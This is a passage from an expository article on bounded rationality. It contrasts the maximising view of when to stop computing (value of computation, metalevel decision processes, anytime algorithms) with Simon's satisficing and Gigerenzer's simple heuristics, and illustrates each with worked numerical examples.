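If this proposal is right, what looks like a shortage of resources is an organisational limit that comes from a useful trade-off. The effects of practice fit this reading. A learner driver can barely hold a conversation while driving, but an experienced one talks without trouble, presumably because long training has separated the two activities. The limit stays fixed during a single driving lesson but can change over a year. The proposal rests largely on computational models, and it does not rule out that the brain is also short of some resource. It also fits poorly with Doyle's idea that a limit can be relaxed by decision, because evolution and childhood learning set most of the trade-off and the person had little say in it.

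## The maximising view of when to think and when to stop

An agent with fixed limits still has to choose how to use its time, memory and methods. On one view, it should make these choices as it makes any other, by maximising expected utility. Each computation, meaning a single step of reasoning such as examining a chess move or adding up a column of figures, is then an action that uses time and memory and has an uncertain result. The agent should therefore perform it only if the expected benefit outweighs the value of the time and memory used.

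### Computations as actions

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to the decision analyst James Matheson, who in 1968 borrowed it from the theory of the value of information. It also credits Good, who independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. In the late 1980s the computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied it to medical decisions, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied it to game-playing programs. Russell and Wefald set out their approach at length in *Do the Right Thing* (1991).

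The case for the view is clearest when the agent can buy the computation. Suppose a firm can pay a consultant £500 for a calculation that would help it choose between two sites. The firm should compare the fee with how much the answer is likely to improve its choice. Now suppose that an employee could do the same calculation in time that would otherwise earn the firm £500. The cost and the likely benefit are the same, so the firm should decide in the same way. It is hard to see why it should decide differently when the firm is one person who does the calculation in their head.

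An agent must also choose between thinking and acting, so it needs a common scale for both. *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) divides the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best action available after the computation. The inference-related value covers the drawbacks of the reasoning itself, such as delay or a doctor's difficulty in following how a program reached its advice.

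Suppose a program could raise the expected benefit of a treatment from 80 to 86 points by analysing the case for ten more minutes. If the patient loses one point for every minute of delay, the analysis gains 6 points but loses 10, for a net loss of 4. If the patient loses a tenth of a point per minute, the analysis produces a net gain of 5. The two cases differ only in urgency.

The maximising view can also justify rules of thumb, just as it justified flipping a coin for the slow agent. Horvitz criticised researchers for adopting simple rules without asking how much they lost by doing so, which may be a great deal when the stakes are high.

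### Why thinking can pay without new evidence

The theory of the value of information was about observations, such as a test drill for oil. A computation tells the agent nothing new about the outside world, which is why Savage found the cost of computing a digit of π hard to fit into decision theory. The computation can still be valuable because the agent is uncertain about what its existing information implies.

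A chess player can see the whole board and knows all the rules, and together these determine whether a move wins with best play. She may still reasonably give the move a 60 per cent chance of winning, then raise this to 90 per cent after ten minutes of analysis. I. J. Good called such probabilities dynamic because they can change through thought alone.

A passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki extends the idea to mathematical proof by treating the search for a proof as a game. The reasoner chooses between ways to prove something, and where a proof needs several lemmas, an imaginary opponent chooses which one to challenge. Suppose a theorem follows either from two lemmas together, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, or from a third lemma alone, with a probability of 0.5. The opponent would challenge the weaker lemma of the pair, so the joint route gets 0.6. The reasoner prefers that to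 0.5, so the theorem gets what the passage calls a "superficial probability" of 0.6. If an hour's work proved the third lemma, this would rise to 1. The method is crude, since if the lemmas were independent, the chance that at least one route works would be 0.77. But the reasoner can calculate the superficial probability quickly and revise it as it works.

*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) gives an example in which the benefit of thinking is easy to calculate. Someone can take either $100 or a box, which is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If he treats the ten possible digits as equally likely, the box is worth $180 on average, so he should take it. If he computes the digit first, he has a nine in ten chance of getting $200 from the box and otherwise takes the $100, for an average of $190. The computation is therefore worth up to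 $10 to him, even though the definition of √2 already determined the digit.

This calculation treats nine logically impossible states as possible, in line with Hacking's 1967 suggestion. Lipman raises three problems with simply adding such states to the standard theory.

Someone who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, and thinks each could take any value, needs at least 100,000 states in place of one. The theory then requires this limited person to rank every possible bet over all of those states. Some of the added states are very strange, such as one in which multiplication works as usual but 200 times 1 is not 200. The theory would also require the person to have sensible preferences when given contradictory information, such as that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

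Lipman avoids these problems by working backwards from the agent's preferences. If someone prefers $100 to the box, he must think the box might be empty, so the theorist adds an impossible state in which it is. This shows that a theorist can combine expected utility with ignorance of logic, which Savage had doubted. But his method describes the agent from outside and doesn't help the agent decide what to compute. Lipman says it makes no sense to ask how the agent could do the calculation in the model, because it is only the theorist's way of representing what the agent does. An agent that wants guidance has to assign its own probabilities to the results of its computations, as the man with the box did.

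### What one computation is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is worth either 14 or 2, with equal chance, and a computation would reveal which. If the agent doesn't run the computation, B is worth 8 on average, so the agent takes A and gets 10. If the agent runs it, the agent takes B when B is worth 14 and A otherwise, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. The computation therefore raises the expected payoff by 2, before subtracting whatever the agent gives up to run it. If that is 1, the agent expects a net 11 and should run the computation, but if it is 3, the net would be 9 and the agent should take A at once.

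The value of a computation that the agent will follow with an immediate choice is therefore

value = E(payoff of the best option after the computation) − payoff expected from the best option now − cost

where E stands for the average over the computation's possible results. The agent doesn't expect the computation to make B look better. Its estimate of B is 8 beforehand, and the average of the two possible later estimates, 14 and 2, is also 8. The gain comes from being able to take B only when B is good.

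A computation therefore has value only if some result would change the choice. If A were worth 15, the agent would take A whatever it learned about B. If the computation lowers the payoff by 1, it is worth doing only when A is worth between 4 and 12, and it is worth most when A is worth 8, the same as B's average. The gain also depends on how accurate the computation is. With A worth 10 and a computation that is right 80 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises the estimate of B only to 11.6, and the gain falls from 2 to 0.8. If the computation is right less than two-thirds of the time, it has no value, because even a favourable result leaves the estimate of B below 10.

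In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), Russell gives the general formula for a program that is choosing a move in a game. Let α be the value of the move that currently looks best, and suppose the program is thinking about examining some other move. If p(x) is the probability density of that move's value after the computation, then

expected gain = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α

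In the example, α is 10 and the only result above it is 14, with a probability of one half, so the gain is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

Russell uses the formula to identify computations that a program can skip. Suppose the best move so far is worth 5, and the program has found a reply to another move that would leave it with only 3. The opponent can choose that reply, so examining the other replies cannot raise the move's value above 3 and is useless unless there is reason to doubt the 3. A standard chess program often skips such computations by fixed rules, while Russell derives the same decisions from the general principle that a computation must be able to change the choice of move. His program then repeatedly performs the remaining computation with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the time it takes. When no computation has a positive net benefit, the program makes the move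 that looks best.

### The metalevel decision process

An agent usually performs several computations before it acts, and the result of each affects which one it should perform next. To handle this, researchers separate the object level, which is the problem the agent wants to solve, from the meta level, which is the problem of choosing its computations. They describe the meta level as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices with uncertain results. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define it by four things:

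- belief states, which record what the agent currently thinks about its options
- computations, together with the choice to stop thinking and act
- transitions, which give the probability that a computation will move the agent from one belief state to another
- rewards, which are negative for each computation (its cost) and, on stopping, equal the expected payoff of the option that then looks best.

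For example, a program might estimate how good a move is by playing random games from the resulting position. If it initially treats every winning rate as equally likely, its estimate after s wins and f losses is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one win. The next game is then a win with probability 2/3, which would raise the estimate to 3/4, or a loss with probability 1/3, which would return it to 1/2. The belief state consists of the win and loss counts for each move, and the formula gives the transition probabilities.

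A policy is a rule that specifies, for every belief state, which computation to perform or whether to stop. The best policy maximises the expected payoff of the final choice minus the total cost of the computations. To find it, the agent needs a broader definition of a computation's value than before. The value is now the expected improvement in the final choice if the agent performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of that computation and any that follow. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

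### Where looking one step ahead fails

Working out the best way to continue reasoning can take far more work than solving the original problem. Many systems therefore use the shortcut of valuing each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues call this rule myopic, and it can fail badly even in a small problem.

Suppose A is worth 10 again. B is now worth 7 plus two unknown parts, each of which is +2 or −2 with equal chance. A separate computation would reveal each part, at a loss of 0.05 in value. If the agent performs only one computation, its estimate of B becomes either 9 or 5. Both are below 10, so neither computation can change the choice by itself, and an agent following a one-step rule values each at −0.05 and takes A.

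But if both parts are +2, which happens a quarter of the time, B is worth 11. Performing both computations therefore raises the expected payoff by 0.25, or by 0.15 after subtracting 0.05 for each computation. The agent can do better by stopping if the first result is bad, since B can then be worth at most 7. This way it performs the second computation only half the time, so the average amount subtracted falls to 0.075 and the net gain rises to 0.175. The table shows how to find this policy by working backwards from the last computation.

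| What the agent has found | Estimate of B | Payoff if it stops | Expected payoff if it computes another part, net of the remaining costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part is +2 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 = 10.45 |
| First part is −2 | 5 | 10 | 10 − 0.05 = 9.95 |
| Nothing yet | 7 | 10 | 0.5 × 10.45 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 = 10.175 |

The one-step rule would lead to the right decision after either result of the first computation, so its only mistake is never performing that computation.

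In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald used the one-step assumption to control search in Othello. Their program played well, although they showed that the assumption does not hold in general. It is safe when each computation improves the choice by less than the one before. It fails when an agent needs several results before it can justify changing its mind.

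Callaway and colleagues illustrate this with an official who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can run slow simulations of the damage, one city at a time. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then hits is very harmful, so one reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify leaving people there, while two or three might be. A one-step rule counts only the benefit of the next simulation, so it could lead her to run none.

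Hay and colleagues propose a less short-sighted rule for problems in which each computation bears on only one option. Under their "blinkered" policy, the agent considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. In the example, both computations are about B, so the agent finds the full gain of 0.175. It can solve a separate small problem for each option, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of options.

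The blinkered policy can miss gains that depend on two options at once. Suppose A is worth 8 or 12 and B is worth 5 or 9, each with equal probability, and one computation reveals the value of either option but reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05. Neither result alone can change the choice, since A at its worst still beats B's average of 7, and B at its best is still below A's average of 10. The agent gains by switching only if A is worth 8 and B is worth 9, which again has a probability of a quarter, and the gain is then 1. The best policy is to check A first and check B only if A is worth 8, for the same net gain of 0.175. The blinkered policy stops at once, as the one-step rule does.

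### What the best policy looks like

Hay and colleagues proved two results about the one-step rule for cases where every computation lowers the agent's utility by the same fixed amount. First, whenever the rule prescribes another computation, so does the best policy, so an agent following the rule can stop too early but never too late. Second, if the rule prescribes stopping now and in every belief state the agent could reach from here, then stopping now is best. The example with two unknown parts doesn't meet this second condition, because the rule would prescribe continuing after a good first result.

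They also proved a limit on the average number of computations under the best policy. The limit is the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. The value of perfect information is how much the agent would gain, on average, if it could learn the true worth of every option without computing. If the average exceeded the limit, the agent would expect to lose more by computing than it could gain, and would do better to stop at once. In the example with two unknown parts, the limit is 0.25 / 0.05 = 5, while the best policy performs 1.5 computations on average. Since the average is finite, the best policy eventually stops with probability one.

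Hay and colleagues show that a rational agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. In their example, one option succeeds half the time, and the other has a success rate of either one-third or two-thirds, with equal chance. A success is worth 1, and the agent can give up some value to simulate the uncertain option. Only the difference between the numbers of simulated successes and failures matters, because each success doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate and each failure halves them.

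If each simulation costs 0.006, for example, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Whenever the score is even, the chance that it will be even again two simulations later is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. (The paper gives one-third, but 4/9 follows from its own success rates.) The agent stops after 3.6 simulations on average, but about three times in 10,000 it will still be undecided after 20, and there is no upper limit on how many it may run.

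In a long run of this kind, an agent can lose more by thinking than it could gain by choosing well, and still be right to continue. When the score is even, its beliefs are the same as they were at the start. It cannot recover what it has already lost, so thinking is still worthwhile if it was at the start. The policy is good on average, although it occasionally leads to very large losses.

Some problems do have a fixed maximum number of simulations. Suppose one option has a known success rate λ, and every success rate for the other is equally likely at first. If each simulation reduces the payoff by c, the best policy runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. For λ = 0.5 and c = 0.001, that is 247. The maximum exists because each new result changes the estimate less as results accumulate, until no single result, then or later, could improve the expected payoff by enough to make up for c. This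 also makes the best policy practical to compute, in time that grows with the square of 1/c.

They also studied the order in which an agent should think about its options. Game programs had often borrowed rules for this from bandit problems, in which a gambler decides which of several slot machines to play. In a standard version, each machine has a score that depends only on its own record, and the gambler should always play the machine with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such score exists for choosing among computations.

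In their example, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chance. The agent also has a fallback of known value. It can learn the true value of A or B, but each check reduces its payoff by 0.2. If the fallback is worth −2, the agent should check A first, which gives an expected net payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for checking B first. If the fallback is worth 1, it should check B first, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for checking A first. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each option separately could give the right order in both.

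The two problems differ because a gambler loses money on every bad machine he tries, while simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A bandit rule therefore too rarely examines options that look poor. It also doesn't specify when to stop, because it is designed for a gambler who keeps playing.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An agent can control its reasoning more easily if its methods give useful answers before they finish. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy (1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that has an answer ready whenever something interrupts it, and whose answers tend to improve the longer it runs. One example is a route planner that starts with a workable route and keeps shortening it.

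Horvitz argued for methods of this kind in 1987, under the name of flexible inference. He wanted the value of an answer to rise smoothly as the method used more resources, and to converge on the value of the complete solution. He noted that computer scientists usually measured how long an algorithm takes to finish, as if an unfinished computation were worthless, but even a partly sorted file may be useful. However, a method that keeps producing usable partial answers typically takes longer to reach the complete one.

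*Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 1989) introduces one such method, for calculating probabilities in networks of related facts. The method produces an upper and a lower bound on a probability, and the bounds move closer together as the computation proceeds. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of a disease is above 0.3. Once the program has shown that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.9, the doctor can begin treatment without waiting for the exact figure, because it could not change the decision.

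To decide how long to run an anytime algorithm, an agent needs the algorithm's performance profile, which gives the expected quality of the answer after each amount of time. In the profile in this table, the answer is worth 0 at the start, and each minute closes half the remaining gap to a perfect answer worth 10.

| Minutes | Expected quality | Gain in the last minute | Net value if a minute costs 1 | Net value if a minute costs 2 |
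|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 5.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 0.63 | 5.38 | 1.38 |

The agent should continue as long as the next minute of thinking is expected to add more value than the delay takes away. It should therefore stop after three minutes if each minute of delay takes away 1, and after two if it takes away 2. Looking one minute ahead is enough here because each minute adds less than the one before. If the profile were instead flat for two minutes and then rose sharply, an agent looking only one minute ahead would stop too early.

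Dean and Boddy were interested in agents that have to divide their time among several problems. Suppose an agent has five minutes for two problems, the one in the table and another with the same profile but half the value. The best division is three minutes on the first and two on the second, for a total of 8.75 + 3.75 = 12.5. Spending all five minutes on the first would yield only about 9.7.

Some methods produce a good answer only if they know in advance how long they have. Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed the theory of performance profiles further with Russell, called these contract algorithms. An agent can turn one into an anytime algorithm by running it repeatedly with limits of one minute, two minutes, four minutes and so on, and keeping the best answer. If an interruption comes just before the eight-minute run ends, the agent has used almost 15 minutes and has the answer from a four-minute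 run. At worst, it takes about four times as long as it would have if it had known the deadline.

*Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) reports Zilberstein's definition of a bounded rational agent as one that controls its given method of deliberation as well as possible. An agent with only a poor route planner can meet this modest standard by stopping the planner at the right moment, even though it will still arrive late.

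### Where the probabilities and costs come from

The main objection to the maximising view is that an agent rarely knows the numbers needed to apply it. To value a computation, the agent needs probabilities for results it hasn't yet obtained, an estimate of how each result would affect its choice, and a value for its time. Horvitz acknowledges that such a system often needs extensive knowledge of the subject and of how its own methods behave. He also says that no formal theory explains how to set up a problem, including which possibilities to consider. If an agent has left out the best option, it will not find that option by valuing computations about the others.

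Rough estimates are often enough, however. In the example where B is worth 14 or 2 and computing reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should compute if the chance of 14 is anywhere between 25 and 87.5 per cent, so it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 40 or 70 per cent. Mistakes near the edge of the range also do little harm. If the agent thinks the chance is 20 per cent and it is really 30, it wrongly decides not to compute, but loses only 0.2 on average. If the chance is really 50 per cent, the average loss rises to 1.

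In some cases an agent can do without prior probabilities. Hay and colleagues derived upper limits on the value of further simulations that hold for any distribution of results between 0 and 1, provided the results are independent. The limits depend on how likely new results are to reverse the ranking of two options. If two options differ by 0.2 after 100 simulations of each, the chance of a reversal is below 1 per cent. If they differ by 0.05, the formula gives no useful limit. The agent can therefore recognise some cases where more thinking is pointless, though it still needs a figure for how much expected gain would justify another simulation. In their work on Go, Hay and colleagues found a suitable figure by playing trial games.

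The more general reply is that an agent can learn the numbers from experience. A person facing one decision may have no idea how much another hour of thought would help, but a program that solves thousands of similar problems can keep records. Russell's Othello program estimated the likely results of its searches from statistics he had gathered on earlier positions. In *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), Horvitz, Gregory Cooper and David Heckerman valued further inference using only partial knowledge of how inference tends to progress, and noted that a system can learn and refine this knowledge. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a similar practice in automated machine learning, where a program searches for a good learning method for a new data set. One such program, auto-sklearn, starts with methods that worked well on earlier data sets.

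Callaway and colleagues had a program learn how to value computations directly. They reasoned that the value of the information from thinking usually lies between the value of one more computation and the value of perfect information, both of which are much easier to calculate than the value of the best continuation. The program estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of such quantities, minus a weighted cost. It tries different weights on many practice problems and keeps those that give the highest payoff after costs.

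In one test, the program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 point if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which reduced its score. Across a range of deductions, it scored at most about 5 per cent below the best possible policy, and on average 20 per cent above the one-step rule. In a separate analysis of the same task, Callaway and colleagues found that when each computation reduced the score by 0.1, the one-step value predicted the true value perfectly. When the deduction was only 0.001, the value of perfect information was the more important predictor. This makes sense, since an agent needs to look beyond the next computation only when the deduction is small enough to make further ones worthwhile.

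If an agent that learns from experience wrongly believes a kind of thinking is useless, it will not do it and so will never discover the mistake. It has to perform some computations that seem wasteful to find out whether they are, so learning takes more computation.

The reply also depends on having many similar problems to learn from. A game program or a hospital's diagnostic system has them. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may face that decision only once, and can use past experience only by treating it as a member of a broader class, such as large choices that are hard to reverse. Different classes could suggest very different amounts of thought, and the expected-utility formula doesn't determine which class to use.

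## The satisficing view of good reasoning

Someone deciding whether to emigrate may have no way to estimate what another week of thought would be worth, so on the maximising view they don't know when to stop. On Simon's own, less demanding view, they can list what they need, such as a visa, a job and a school, look into a few countries, and stop at the first one that is acceptable in every respect. Simon would regard this as appropriate deliberation, even if nobody can show that it best balances the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes.

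Simon thought that in most real problems, as in the travelling salesman problem, no procedure a person could carry out would find the best option. He presented this as an observation about the world, which is very complex compared with the human mind. If he was right, researchers can learn much about good reasoning by studying people who decide well.

### How chess players find a move

Simon's main example was chess. Every position has a best move, but in most positions neither people nor computers can prove which move it is. Apart from catalogues of openings, chess books therefore mostly give advice about procedure, such as which features of a position to look for and which moves to examine.

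The psychologist Adriaan de Groot pioneered the study of how expert chess players choose a move, and Simon's group at Carnegie Mellon University continued it. Simon drew three conclusions from this research. Experts search very selectively, seldom considering as many as 100 branches before they move. They remember a large collection of common patterns of pieces and ways to exploit them, which is how a master can beat many weaker opponents at once while taking a few seconds over each move. They also form an aspiration for the position and stop searching when they find a move that meets it.

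For example, a chess player who is a pawn ahead might look for a move that keeps the extra pawn. If every move she tries loses it, she may settle for a draw. If she notices that her opponent's king is exposed, she may start looking for a win. She never estimates how much another minute of analysis would be worth.

Simon also wrote in 1976 that any strong club player was far better than the best chess program. Programs now beat the best human players by examining far more positions than a person could, so the human method isn't the best one for a machine with different abilities. But these programs can't calculate the best move in most positions either, and they rely on selective search and rough estimates of who is ahead. Simon's narrower point, that a player can choose well without finding an optimum, still holds.

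He believed that experienced business people decide in much the same way, but he had less evidence for this. He cited field studies of an investment officer and of management students looking for jobs, and admitted that he could not supply many more recent ones.

### Satisficing step by step

Simon described this way of choosing in 1955 and named it satisficing a year later. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, summarise his basic model in three steps:

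1. Set an aspiration level, which is the least the agent will accept.
2. Examine options until one meets or exceeds the level, and take it.
3. If no option has met the level within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and return to step 2.

The level can rise or fall. Simon imagined someone selling a house who starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it up or down as offers come in, until he accepts one, without calculating any probabilities. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a version for options with several attributes. The agent raises the level for an attribute when an option meets it and lowers the level when the option falls short. Once no level can go any higher, the agent takes the option that meets them all.

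Setting separate levels for rent, distance and quiet avoids having to put them on a common scale. Someone looking for a flat can insist on a rent below £1,200, a journey of less than half an hour and a quiet street, without deciding how much extra rent a shorter journey is worth. The drawback is that they would reject a silent flat two minutes from work because the rent was £1,210, and accept one that barely met all three conditions.

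Used-car dealers set prices in a similar way. Artinger and Gigerenzer studied an online market in 2016 and found that virtually all the dealers started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. A dealer may therefore offer two nearly identical cars at different prices because one has been for sale longer. Dealers with more competitors nearby cut their prices sooner, which makes sense because a few weeks without a sale are stronger evidence in a busy market that the price is too high.

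### Selling a house with and without the facts

Suppose a man is selling a house, and each offer is equally likely to be any amount from £200,000 to £300,000. Waiting for an offer costs him £2,000, and a buyer he refuses doesn't come back. He should accept an offer when the expected gain from waiting for another is no more than £2,000. If he has an offer of £280,000, the next has a one-in-five chance of being higher, and if it is, it will be higher by £10,000 on average. The expected gain is exactly £2,000, so £280,000 is the lowest offer he should accept. With this minimum, he waits for five offers on average and sells for an average of £290,000, which leaves £280,000 after costs. A minimum of £250,000 would leave him with an average of £271,000, and a minimum of £290,000 with £275,000.

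In this case the optimal policy is also a satisficing policy, because the seller fixes a level and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon derived such a policy in an appendix to his 1955 paper, but he pointed out that to find the right level, the seller needs almost complete information about the offers he might receive.

Now suppose the seller doesn't know the range. He starts with a level of £300,000 and lowers it by £10,000 after every two refusals. The table shows what he is left with on average in three markets. In each market, all offers within the range are equally likely. The table also shows the results for a seller who knows the range and for one who wrongly assumes that £280,000 is always the right level.

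| Actual range of offers | Seller who knows the range | Seller who lowers the level | Seller who always insists on £280,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 to £300,000 | £280,000 | £272,900 | £280,000 |
| £150,000 to £250,000 | £230,000 | £202,900 | Never sells |
| £250,000 to £350,000 | £330,000 | £319,700 | £312,100 |

In the middle market, the satisficing seller loses about £7,000 through ignorance. In the weak market he loses about £27,000, mostly because he refuses 12 offers before his level drops far enough to accept one. He still sells the house, which the seller with the fixed level never does.

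A maximiser could advise him to assign a probability to each possible range and revise the probabilities after every offer. Statisticians have methods for this, but he would first need a list of the possible ranges and a probability for each. If he has neither, he cannot do the calculation, but he can still follow the three steps as they stand.

In some problems an agent can find an optimal level without knowing the distribution. Suppose an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and cares only about getting the very best one. She does best to reject the first 37 per cent and then take the first candidate who is better than everyone so far. To do this, she only has to know how many candidates there will be and rank those she has seen. Artinger and colleagues cite work by Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller showing that she should start choosing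 sooner if she instead wants a high value on average.

Artinger and colleagues conclude that how well satisficing works depends on what the agent can know. Optimisation sets the standard when the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities and can do the calculation, and satisficing can then fall short of it. Satisficing may do better than more elaborate methods when the calculation is infeasible or the agent cannot list everything that might happen. They note that Savage placed such cases outside his theory and gave planning a picnic as one example.

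### The adaptive toolbox

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and Selten developed Simon's position into the idea of an adaptive toolbox, a collection of simple rules, or heuristics, each suited to certain kinds of problem. A heuristic typically has a search rule for where to look for information, a stopping rule for when to stop looking, and a decision rule for what to choose based on what was found. Satisficing is a family of such heuristics in which the stopping rule uses an aspiration level.

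Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the example of a doctor who has to classify a heart-attack patient as high or low risk. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, she classifies the patient as high risk and stops. Otherwise she checks the patient's age, and classifies anyone under 62.5 as low risk. For older patients, the classification depends on whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. This procedure was more accurate than some complex statistical methods that used many more measurements. But Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that constructing such a decision tree can take a great deal of computation, so the procedure may be simple for the doctor only because statisticians did that computation beforehand.

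A heuristic called Take The Best needs less preparation. It predicts which of two things ranks higher on some measure, using clues that are each present (1) or absent (0). *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates it with homelessness in American cities, using data published in 1987.

| Clue, most reliable first | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
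|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

The user looks at the clues in order of reliability, stops at the first one that only one of the two cities has, and predicts that this city has more homelessness. Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago doesn't, so the user picks Los Angeles. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so the user moves on to vacant homes and picks Chicago. Both predictions are correct. Between Chicago and New York, the user wrongly picks New York, because only New York has rent control. Counting all the clues would lead to the same mistake, since New York has five and Chicago four.

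The reliability of a clue, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call its validity, is

validity = R / (R + W)

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong predictions that the clue gives on its own, among pairs where only one member has it. For rent control the figure is 0.90.

### When a simpler rule predicts better

Take The Best ignores most of the information, so one would expect it to be quick but less accurate. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this in 1999 on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each problem had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 clues. For each one, they fitted the methods to half of the objects and tested them on the other half.

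Take The Best had two main rivals. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives each clue a weight and chooses the weights that fit the known cases most closely. The other rival counted the clues in favour of each object. A fourth method, Minimalist, worked like Take The Best but looked at the clues in random order.

On the homelessness problem, regression fitted the known cities best, but Take The Best made the most accurate predictions for new ones. Take The Best and Minimalist used between two and three clues on average, while the other methods used all six. Across all 20 problems, Take The Best again predicted more accurately than regression and counting. Minimalist was only a little less accurate, although it and Take The Best both used fewer than a third of the clues.

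Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage showed even more directly that extra calculation can do harm. They took the 83 German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants and used nine clues to predict which of two cities had more people. Nine clues can be put in 362,880 orders. Trying them all on half of the cities gives the order that works best there, but on the remaining cities this order predicted less accurately than the simple order by validity. Searching for the best order would therefore have been a mistake even if it had taken no time or effort.

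A flexible method can do worse than a simpler one because it fits the chance variation in its sample as well as the real pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. Suppose a café sells ten cakes a day on average, with a standard deviation of three. An owner who always assumes an average of nine is wrong by one, for a squared error of 1. An owner who averages the sales of the last n days has an expected squared error of 9/n. This is 2.25 with four days of records, so the fixed guess is better, but it falls to 0.25 with 36 days, which makes the average better. The fixed guess has a constant bias, but unlike the average, it doesn't vary with the sample.

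In problems like these, the method that takes less effort is also more accurate, which researchers call a less-is-more effect. Many psychologists explain shortcuts as a trade-off in which people accept less accuracy to save effort, but that explanation doesn't fit these problems.

The effect depends on the problem and on the rival method. No weighted sum can beat Take The Best when each clue outweighs all the less important ones combined, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, but only four of the 20 problems had this structure. Take The Best also tends to beat simple counting when there are few clues relative to the number of objects, whereas counting does better when there are many. In a separate comparison on the 20 problems, Martignon and Kathryn Laskey found that a Bayesian network, which estimates how the clues depend on one another, predicted slightly better than Take The Best. The improvement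 was at most three percentage points and took days of computing, but it means that more calculation could still improve on Take The Best.

Artinger and colleagues describe other evidence from a study in which Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim set out to show that a statistical model was better than a rule of thumb at predicting which customers would buy again. The rule predicted that customers would return if they had bought something within a set number of days. In data from three industries, it did as well as the model or better.

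These results conflict with the maximising view less than they seem to. On that view, a free computation can never lower the expected payoff, because the agent can always ignore the result. But this holds only if the agent's probabilities allow for everything it is unsure about, and regression fails that condition because it treats the best-fitting weights as if they were the true ones. An agent that allowed for its uncertainty about the weights would move extreme ones towards a cautious starting value, as many modern statistical methods do. The maximiser can therefore accept the less-is-more results and conclude that an incomplete calculation may be worse than none. A practical conflict remains, because the agent still has to get the cautious starting value from somewhere, and a simple rule may do as well without it.

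### Whether "good enough" needs a standard

Maximisers object that words like "appropriate" and "good enough" mean nothing without a standard. The house seller would be satisficing if he took the first offer above £210,000, but this would leave him with only about £253,000 on average. To explain why that threshold is too low, we have to refer to the offers he could expect and the cost of waiting for them. That looks like the maximiser's calculation, with satisficing as a rough approximation of it.

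Simon agreed that one can formally describe satisficing as optimising, by adding a cost of computation and working out the best place to stop. But he thought there was still an important difference, because the task was now to devise workable procedures for making reasonable choices, and describing the optimum doesn't provide them. Todd and Gigerenzer go further, arguing that although it sounds plausible to stop when the costs of search outweigh the benefits, working out those costs and benefits can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem. In their view, requiring this calculation brings back the unlimited reasoner that the theory was supposed to replace.

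This is a good reply to anyone who wants the agent to do the calculation, but it is less effective against someone who only wants to judge the agent's rule from outside, as in the table of house sales. Gigerenzer and his colleagues have their own standard for that purpose, called ecological rationality. A rule is ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the environment in which the agent uses it. Researchers measure this by comparing the rule's profits or correct predictions with those of other rules.

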